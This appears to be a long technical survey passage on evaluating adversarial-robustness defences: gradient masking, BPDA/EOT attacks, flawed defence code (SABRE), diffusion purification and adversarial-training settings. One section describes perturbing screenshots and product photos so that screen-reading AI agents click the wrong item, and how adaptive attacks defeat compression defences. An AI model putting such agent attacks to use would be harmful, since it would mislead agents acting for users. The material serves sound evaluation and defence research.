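Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to three bits, which leaves eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1). A value of 0.49 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. If an attack raises the value slightly, it still rounds to 3/7, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, so it never changes the image, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

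The adversary can still do damage, because a budget of 8/255 is enough to raise a pixel from 0.49, which rounds to 3/7, to 0.52, which rounds to 4/7. The network then receives a change of 1/7, or about 36 steps on the 0–255 scale, although the adversary changed the pixel by at most 8. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 44% of them lie close enough to a rounding threshold for the adversary to do this, and rounding cancels any change to the rest. Rounding to the usual 256 levels has little effect at this budget, as Valentim and colleagues found when they saved their altered images as 8-bit files.

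JPEG compression causes the same problem, because it converts small blocks of the image to frequency coefficients and rounds them. Athalye and colleagues call the resulting gradients "shattered". Random steps produce noisy gradients. With random cropping, for example, the attack computes a gradient for one crop, and the system then uses a different one. When a defence runs a neural network many times in a row, the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow too large to use.

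### The two corrections

For steps without a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real step on the forward pass, so the loss is correct, and replaces the step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Many defences return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest approximation is the identity, which treats the step as if it changed nothing:

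$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Here g is the pre-processing step, f is the network together with its loss, and x̂ is the current image. In the rounding example, the attack computes the gradient at the rounded value 3/7 and applies it to the original value 0.49. If the gradient is positive and the step size is 2/255, the value passes 0.5 after two steps and the network receives 4/7.

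Each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The approximation should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

Random steps need expectation over transformation (EOT). At every attack step, the attack draws several random versions of the transformation t and averages their gradients:

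$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The average gradient points towards a change that works for most random draws, whereas a single gradient may point towards one that works for only one draw. Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, Athalye and colleagues found that averaging k = 10 gradients was enough, and they reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation of that defence used an attack that took a single gradient step.

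A sound evaluation uses the exact gradient where one exists, approximates steps that lack one, and averages gradients over any random transformations. It then tests the final adversarial image on the complete system with new random draws.

### Image transformations as defences

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five ways to transform an image before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. Random cropping with rescaling, rounding to three bits, and JPEG compression were familiar. The other two, total variance minimisation and image quilting, rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches. The researchers expected both methods to be hard to circumvent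 because they are random and not differentiable.

In the first set of tests, the adversary knew the network but not the transformation. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops kept accuracy at 40–60%, and the two rebuilding methods kept it at 30–40%, compared with a maximum of 76% for the network. Athalye and colleagues then used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against rounding and JPEG, and both techniques against the rebuilding methods. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

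The defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relies on randomness alone. It enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The table shows results for one network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change with a very small L2 norm. The test used only images that the network classified correctly without the defence.

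| Patterns the attack prepared for | Accuracy on those patterns | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 1.1% | 97.4% |
| 21 patterns at once | 0.6% | 62.9% |

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues enlarged the adversarial images from 330 to 331 pixels on each side, and accuracy rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. They concluded that resizing by one pixel can effectively destroy an attack's ability to transfer. The gain probably has more to do with the attack than with resizing. An attack that minimises the size of its change stops just past the point where the label flips, so almost any disturbance can flip it back. Against a one-step attack that used its whole budget, the extra pixel raised accuracy only from 30.8% to 56.2%.

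Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a few random patterns per step to estimate the average gradient. With Inception-v3, the network in the table, the lowest accuracy the defence's designers had obtained was 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if the image fooled the system in ten out of ten random draws.

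A pre-processing step that hides the gradient can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never trained on strong adversarial examples.

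By 2020, papers proposing defences commonly included adaptive attacks, but the quality of these attacks varied. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. They designed a separate attack for each defence and argue that no automatic procedure can replace this work.

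Randomness may still make attacks harder. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, found that BPDA and EOT defeated all three randomised defences they tested, but that more randomness forced the attacks to use more steps or larger changes. They suggest that such defences could help where an attacker has to work in real time. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, arguing that a defence is no more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. These positions are compatible if a paper states the time limit as part of its threat model, but ordinary robust accuracy is defined without such a limit.

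### SABRE and its evaluation code

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted SABRE, a defence that processes each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defence.

Some published results were impossible. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that SABRE reportedly kept about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. On a speech task, reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

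SABRE's evaluation overstated its robustness because one line of code wrapped the pre-processing step in BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which made the attack use the identity as the step's gradient. The step was already differentiable, so this replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed only the wrapper, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5% at a budget of 0.3. Increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

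SABRE's designers then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one with a similarly small change.

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The identity replaced a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient with the wrong sign | Add BPDA around that step | 0% |
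| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The second version shows that a differentiable function can still mislead an attack. For an input x, its rounding function, which was meant to have a usable gradient, returns the rounded value minus e·x, where e is a small constant. The rounded value is constant between thresholds, so the function's slope there is −e. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for an L∞ budget, so even a tiny negative slope sends every step in the wrong direction.

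The second result is limited because SABRE's designers had not yet released a trained CIFAR-10 model, so Carlini had to train one with their code. The third and fourth results use the designers' own model. On handwritten digits, SABRE's second version rounds every pixel to black or white. The corrected attack succeeded on 21% of those images, compared with 13% in earlier work that used only the rounding, so SABRE's other components seem to have made the model less robust.

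Using BPDA was the mistake in the first version and the remedy in the second, so evaluators cannot show that an evaluation is sound just by stating that they used it. They also have to show that the step needed an approximation and that the approximation resembles the step. SABRE's designers claimed robustness to adaptive attacks but had not tried one. According to Carlini, the claim meant only that AutoAttack, which does not adapt to a particular defence, succeeded no more often than PGD.

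### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to an incoming image to drown out a small adversarial change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier, which can protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

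Such purifiers are hard to attack properly because they are random and run a large network many times. Computing the exact gradient with standard backpropagation requires storing the intermediate results of every run, which can exceed a graphics card's memory. The DiffPure evaluation instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the many small denoising steps with a few large ones. The shorter process fits in memory, so they could compute its gradient directly, use it to craft adversarial images and test them on the real defence. *ADBM* (2024) computed the gradient of the full process with checkpointing, which saves the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest on the backward pass. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory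 Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used checkpointing, which kept memory use constant and doubled the running time.

The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All of the re-evaluations averaged 20 random draws per attack step.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers (quoted by Du and colleagues) | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
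| Lee and Kim | Identity (BPDA) | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Direct, through the shorter process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Identity (BPDA) | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 42.75% |

The gradient method accounts for gaps of 28 to 43 points within a single study. The differences between the three lowest figures are too small to interpret. Lee and Kim used 512 test images and Du and colleagues used 510, so the choice of images alone gives each result a margin of error of about four points. Lee and Kim report a standard deviation of 1.44 points over five runs, but every run used the same images, so this reflects only randomness in the attack and the defence.

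BPDA with an identity gradient fails on diffusion purifiers because they do not behave like the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different steps change clean images. Averaging filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression left the images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers altered their structure. An identity gradient is therefore a reasonable approximation for JPEG compression.

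Using the wrong gradient in an attack can even make a defence that lowers robustness appear to raise it. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which adds a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, the network alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. With SODEF, it had 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method and 49.28% when the attack computed the gradient directly. SODEF therefore seemed to add four points but actually lowered robust accuracy by at least four.

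Defences based on energy models, which clean an image with up to 1,500 small random updates, had an even larger gap. Du and colleagues measured 6.08% robust accuracy with exact gradients, whereas the defence's designers had reported 54.90% with BPDA. Du and colleagues had retrained the defence with a smoother activation function, and BPDA gave 49.80% on the retrained model, so the like-for-like drop is about 44 points.

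*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses the weaker gradient, testing a purifier for audio recordings with BPDA and EOT because computing the gradient through the diffusion process was too demanding. Given the image results, the figures it reports under adaptive attack probably overstate the defence's robustness.

Even with good gradients, the choice of attack affects measured robustness. Using the same gradients from the shorter process, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 63.60% for DiffPure under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They recommend PGD with EOT for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

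### Counting the result of a random defence

A random defence may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so evaluators must choose how many random draws determine the result. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one draw per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% in the three trials. With 50 draws per image, averaged into one prediction, it was between 55.00% and 58.33%.

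Averaging also changes the defence, because the average is almost always right on images that most draws classify correctly and almost always wrong on the rest. In the main experiment by Du and colleagues, going from one draw to 50 raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33% and its robust accuracy under L2 attacks from 70.00% to 77.65%. Its robust accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 43.53% to 41.76%. A 50-draw result applies to a system that runs the purifier 50 times per image, which would take too much computation for most deployed systems.

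Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful at the first misclassification can overstate its strength. Suppose a randomised defence misclassifies an image in 10% of draws. If evaluators check the image once after each of 20 attack steps and stop at the first mistake, they will record a success with a probability of 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), even if the attack has no effect. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss term to attack diffusion purifiers, reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and tested the saved images with 50 draws each, robust accuracy was 61.57%.

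Stopping at the first mistake would be appropriate if the adversary can submit the same image repeatedly, because a single misclassification is then enough. At a 10% error rate, the adversary needs ten attempts on average. Most robust accuracies are for a single attempt, so a paper that allows retries needs to state how many.

The number of draws during the attack is a separate setting. In DiffPure's original test, robust accuracy against L∞ attacks stopped falling at five draws per step, though another type of attack needed 20. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) also uses five, while the re-evaluations above use 20. Five may be too few, because the original test relied on adjoint gradients, and extra draws help an attack little when the gradient is inaccurate.

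### Compression and blur before screen-reading agents

The same questions now apply to agents that read screenshots and click on them. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao altered screenshots by at most 16/255 so that two such models would click in the wrong place. They then applied JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight Gaussian blur to the altered screenshots.

| Model and processing | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Untargeted attack success | Targeted attack success |
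|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

These figures may understate how much the filters weakened the attack. The success rates cover only tasks that each model solved on the unprocessed screenshots, and compression alone makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 6% of those. Some of the remaining 19.61% may therefore be ordinary mistakes.

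Ran and Zhao warn that their attack did not account for the filters. The identity function approximates JPEG and blur well, so an adaptive attack would be easy to build. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, cite a similar experiment on another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. JPEG at quality 75 reduced the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attack that included the compression in its search raised it to 53.3%.

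Lin and colleagues ran both kinds of test themselves, first with attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, then with an adaptive attack that included the defence in its search. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL, has to choose the requested product from five on a web page. The adversary alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that leaves the product recognisable. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 pages.

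| Step before the model | Attacks that ignore the step | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The attacker's knowledge of the pre-processing step may not explain the whole fall for JPEG. The adaptive attack was also longer, since it started from the earlier adversarial images and ran 60 more steps on each page. The figures for the diffusion purifiers may still be too high, because the attack averaged only two random draws per attack step. Lin and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds.

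An adversary can benefit from preparing for compression without knowing the exact quality setting. Lin and colleagues tested attacks on photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255. When the defence compressed images at JPEG quality 20, attacks prepared for qualities between 60 and 95 left the model with 66.9% accuracy. Adding an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. At quality 50, close to the original range, the extra attack changed accuracy by only 0.8 points.

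### When the step belongs in the figure

Guo and Xie's defences failed because the evaluations were weak, but pre-processing can still affect robustness. If a shop's website recompresses every photo that sellers upload, it also recompresses the adversary's photo. Robust accuracy for the whole system should include that compression, because an attack that leaves it out tests a different system from the one deployed. Some pre-processing also gives real protection. DiffPure keeps over 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks above, while the same kind of network without a defence keeps almost none.

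A robustness figure for the pre-processing and model together is legitimate if the attack accounts for every step and the paper describes them all. If the paper omits a step, the consequences depend on the attack.

| | The attack accounts for the step | The attack ignores the step |
|---|---|---|
| The paper describes the step | A valid upper bound for the whole system | Probably too high, and readers can see why |
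| The paper omits the step | A valid upper bound that nobody can reproduce | Probably too high, with nothing to warn readers |

An unreported pre-processing step inflates measured robustness when it weakens an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Rounding, compression, random transformations and purification can all do this. If a paper tests a new training method on images that the data loader compressed after the attack, the reported gain may come entirely from the compression, but readers would credit the training method.

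When the attack accounted for the omitted step, the figure is sound but hard to reproduce, because small settings matter. In Lin and colleagues' JPEG experiment, with the attack prepared for the wider range of qualities, the model kept 57.1% accuracy at quality 20 and 47.1% at quality 50. A reader who knows that the system used JPEG but has to guess the quality could miss the published figure by ten points even with a correct attack.

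Accurate robustness figures can still mislead when systems are compared. If only one of two systems includes a purifier, the gap between them reflects the purifier as well as the model. Testing both models with and without the purifier, using an adaptive attack each time, would separate the two effects.

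## Training settings

Adversarial training is sensitive to routine choices, such as the number of passes over the data, so a paper can credit the wrong cause for its result even when its threat model, scale and pre-processing are right. Papers often record these choices only in their code, but readers can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the settings without knowing both.

### Settings in 21 papers

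Pang and colleagues collected the training settings of 21 papers on adversarial training with CIFAR-10, taking some settings from released code. The number of epochs (passes over the training images) ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size (images per update) from 32 to 256, and the initial learning rate (which scales the updates) from 0.01 to 0.3. For weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, nine papers used 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴.

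The researchers then trained models with one baseline recipe and changed one setting at a time. The baseline used ten-step PGD at 8/255, a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which smooths the updates. Training lasted 110 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table shows results for WRN-34-10, a wide residual network common in this field.

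| Change from the baseline | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 46.52% |
| AdamW optimiser | 80.72% | 45.79% |
| Training attack stops soon after it fools the model | 88.29% | 50.19% |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the training attack | 87.38% | 51.93% |
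| Softplus activation | 86.60% | 52.70% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 53.00% |
| Learning rate rises gradually over the first ten epochs | 86.35% | 51.96% |
| Perturbation budget rises gradually over the first ten epochs | 86.66% | 51.88% |

### Weight decay

Changing only the weight decay shifts AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8 points, while clean accuracy stays within 0.3 points of 86%. Readers therefore cannot tell from clean accuracy that the training recipes differed. Doubling the network's width raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.1 points.

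Pang and colleagues plotted the model's predictions around test images and found that the larger weight decay left a wider margin between the images and the nearest wrong label. Models with a small weight decay also learned faster and started to lose robust accuracy earlier in training. This earlier decline does not fully explain the difference, because when they cut the learning rate at epoch 40, before the decline began, the models with small weight decay matched the baseline's clean accuracy but were still less robust.

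The effect of weight decay depends on the training method. For two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, raising the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added only 1.1 and 1.4 points. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other data sets, but Singh and colleagues also report that minor changes to the training scheme significantly affect robustness on ImageNet.

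### Optimiser and batch size

Replacing SGD with Adam or AdamW, two optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, gave results about six points lower. Both runs used a single initial learning rate (0.0001) and kept the baseline schedule, so the drop does not show that these optimisers produce weak models. Successful ImageNet recipes use AdamW. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes three models trained with AdamW for 300 epochs and one trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, and states that the recipes differ.

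The effects of batch size and learning rate also depend on each other. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced WRN-34-10's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 as well brought accuracy back up to 55.49%. A larger batch means fewer updates in the same number of epochs, and a higher learning rate mostly compensates by making each update larger.

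### Settings with small effects

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using a mean and a variance. In training mode these come from the current batch, and in evaluation mode they are averages stored during training. Papers differ in which mode they use to generate adversarial examples for training. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. Pang and colleagues explain that training mode records statistics for every intermediate step of the attack, which blurs the stored averages. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust models, attributes a similar loss of clean accuracy to mixing the statistics of clean and adversarial images, and offers a switchable form of batch normalisation.

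Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. It can cause gradient masking, so Pang and colleagues tested it under several strong attacks. On ResNet-18, a small network, smoothing of 0.2 raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the attack.

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, the usual activation function. In TRADES training it added about 1.4 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.1 on WRN-34-10. The same study tested several other activation functions, some of them with a tenth of the baseline weight decay because the usual value worked much worse. The results for those functions therefore reflect the change in weight decay as well as the change in activation function.

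Raising the learning rate or the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training changed the WRN-34-10 result by at most half a point. The small gains also do not accumulate when settings are combined. Smoothing of 0.1 together with Softplus gave 53.01%, about the same as smoothing of 0.2 alone.

Stopping the training attack early raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points. It lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points under ten-step PGD but by 2.0 points under AutoAttack, so evaluating with PGD alone makes early stopping look better than it is.

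### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then falls for the rest of training, even as robust loss on the training images keeps decreasing. They named this "robust overfitting". An ordinary classifier, by contrast, usually keeps improving on test images, or at least does not get worse, as training continues.

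The table gives the best robust accuracy under PGD during training and the average over the last five epochs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data set | Threat model | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
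| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet training continued from a published model, and robust accuracy varied widely across the last epochs, with a standard deviation of about nine points.

With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust accuracy changed more smoothly during training but still fell after its peak, which was lower than with one sudden cut in the learning rate. Larger networks reached higher peaks but also overfitted. On a smaller network, stopping early gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Without early stopping, the best of four standard remedies for overfitting gave 51.2%, and penalties on large weights gave 47.0% or less.

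Robust overfitting still occurs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and fall for a ResNet-18 after the learning rate drops at epoch 100. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, describes adversarial overfitting in ImageNet training with large amounts of synthetic data.

If one paper reports its last checkpoint and another its best, that difference alone can produce a gap of eight points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The term "early stopping" doesn't specify how the checkpoint was chosen, and the researchers may have used accuracy on the test images. In that case, the test set influences the model and the result is partly due to luck. Rice and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out training images. The resulting model had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set,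 compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Losing 0.2 points is acceptable for a clean procedure. The bias from choosing the best checkpoint can be larger when accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch. In a run with 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy over the last five epochs averaged 52.9% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but the best epoch reached 59.8%. Some of that gap is probably due to chance. The attack used to choose the checkpoint also matters, since the checkpoint that does best under ten-step PGD may not do best under AutoAttack.

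### TRADES and plain adversarial training

The ranking of TRADES against plain PGD training has reversed twice as researchers matched more of the settings. TRADES originally had a clear lead, with a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% under PGD. However, its code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate fell, whereas the earlier PGD-trained model had trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They then stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint and reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack.

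That comparison was also confounded. Pang and colleagues found that TRADES had used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and Rice and colleagues 5 × 10⁻⁴. The two methods also generated their training examples differently. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 when both methods use the same settings on WRN-34-10.

| Weight decay | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% |
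| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES leads plain training by 2.2 points at the smaller weight decay and by 1.6 at the larger one, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower. TRADES with its original, smaller weight decay trails plain training with the larger one by 1.3 points. Comparing methods trained with different weight decays can therefore reverse their ranking, even under a sound attack.

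With the larger weight decay, a TRADES model on a wider network (WRN-34-20) reached 54.39%. This put the 2019 method above later entries in the AutoAttack table, including the best of them, a 53.74% model from Pang's own group. Nobody had retuned the newer methods, so the result does not show that they are worse. At the budget of 0.031 that TRADES originally used, its published model scored 53.08%, while Pang's retrained version scored 51.85% with the original weight decay and 54.64% with the new one. The gain is therefore 2.8 points over the retrained model but about 1.6 over the published one, probably because the two training runs differed in other settings, such as the number of epochs.

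### Random seeds

Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, show how much a result varies by chance. In the five-run tests of TRADES described earlier, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 points for one setting and 0.24 for another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three seeds for a PGD-trained model on CIFAR-10.

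These figures give a rough test for published gains. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2·s, so chance alone will often produce gaps of up to about 2.8s. That is 0.3 points for s = 0.10, 0.7 points for s = 0.24 and 1.5 points for s = 0.54. Estimates of s from three or five runs are imprecise.

By this test, the effect of weight decay and TRADES's lead over plain training are real. The gains of 0.5 to 0.8 points from label smoothing and Softplus on WRN-34-10 are borderline, and the effects of batch-normalisation mode and gradual warm-up on robust accuracy could be due to chance.

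Many gaps between published methods are also small. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent methods on one architecture. AWP scores 50.09% on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100, while SOVR scores 49.40% and 24.30%. With a single run of each, a spread of 0.24 points or more between runs would leave their order on CIFAR-10 in doubt. *Robust Alignment* gives standard deviations for some results, including 0.20 points for SOVR on CIFAR-100, which helps readers check whether a gap is larger than the variation between runs. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a new training method scores 22.93% on CIFAR-100 at the smallest budget and an older one scores 22.68%, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.25. Three seeds are too few to establish a difference that small.

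Repeating runs does not remove confounders. Five seeds with the wrong weight decay give a precise average for a badly trained model.

### The attack used in training

The threat model used in adversarial training need not match the one used in the test. RobustBench tests models under the threat model that their designers trained for, and Croce and colleagues list the use of other threat models among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. A mismatched test can still be useful, for example for measuring how a model copes with an attack its designers did not expect. But if one method trained at 4/255 and another at 8/255, a test at 8/255 favours the second for reasons unrelated to its design.

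The norm can matter more than the budget, as with the L∞-trained model discussed earlier, which nearly collapsed under L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness testing, reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 points for ten models.

Models with different training budgets often differ in other conditions too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The first had no adversarial training and averaged 1.0 on its tasks under attack at 4/255. The second has an image encoder adapted to adversarial images with a budget of 2/255. The third had adversarial training at 8/255 throughout, first on web-scale data and then on question answering. The versions differ greatly in robustness, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the budget from that of the additional training. The paper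 accurately describes it as a comparison of different amounts of adversarial training.

Training setups also differ in the number of attack steps. Single-step training replaces the ten PGD steps with one, which saves most of the computation. In tests by Pang and colleagues, the single-step method FastAT reached 44.06% on WRN-34-10, against 52.19% for ten-step training. FastAT trained for 15 epochs instead of 110 and used a different learning-rate schedule, so the gap is not due to the number of steps alone. FastAT needed about a fortieth of the computation, counting one forward and backward pass for each attack step and one for each update.

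Single-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but remains defenceless against stronger ones. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the 2025 study of time-efficient training found that a single-step method called N-FGSM scored 22.68% at the smallest perturbation budget, against 23.78% for ten-step training. At the largest of the four budgets, N-FGSM scored 0.00% and ten-step training scored 4.13%.

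The problem also affects larger models. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), XCiT-L12, a large ImageNet model, had 43.78% AutoAttack accuracy after single-step training and 47.60% after two-step training. The weakness of the single-step version showed up only under AutoAttack. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 52.22%, slightly higher than the 51.50% of a smaller model from the same family.

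### Extra and synthetic data

Extra training images raise robust accuracy by more than most changes of method. Rice and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8% by adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels. No other method they tried improved significantly on early stopping.

RobustBench's flag for extra data does not cover synthetic images. In 2021, the third-placed CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard had trained on a million synthetic images and carried no flag. In a later copy of the leaderboard, included in Carlini's *Initial Query*, the top two entries had each used 50 million synthetic images, also without a flag. This is presumably because the image generators had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. As a result, a model trained on 50 million images and one trained on the original 50,000 both count as "no extra data", although they differ greatly.

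The flag therefore does not reliably show which entries are comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 26.5% of the L∞ entries for CIFAR-10, 23.7% of those for CIFAR-100 and one of the 30 for ImageNet have the flag.

### Model size and compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on model size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images each and fitted the test loss with the formula

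$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, α and β are fitted constants, while B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and it falls as the synthetic images become more realistic. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer images.

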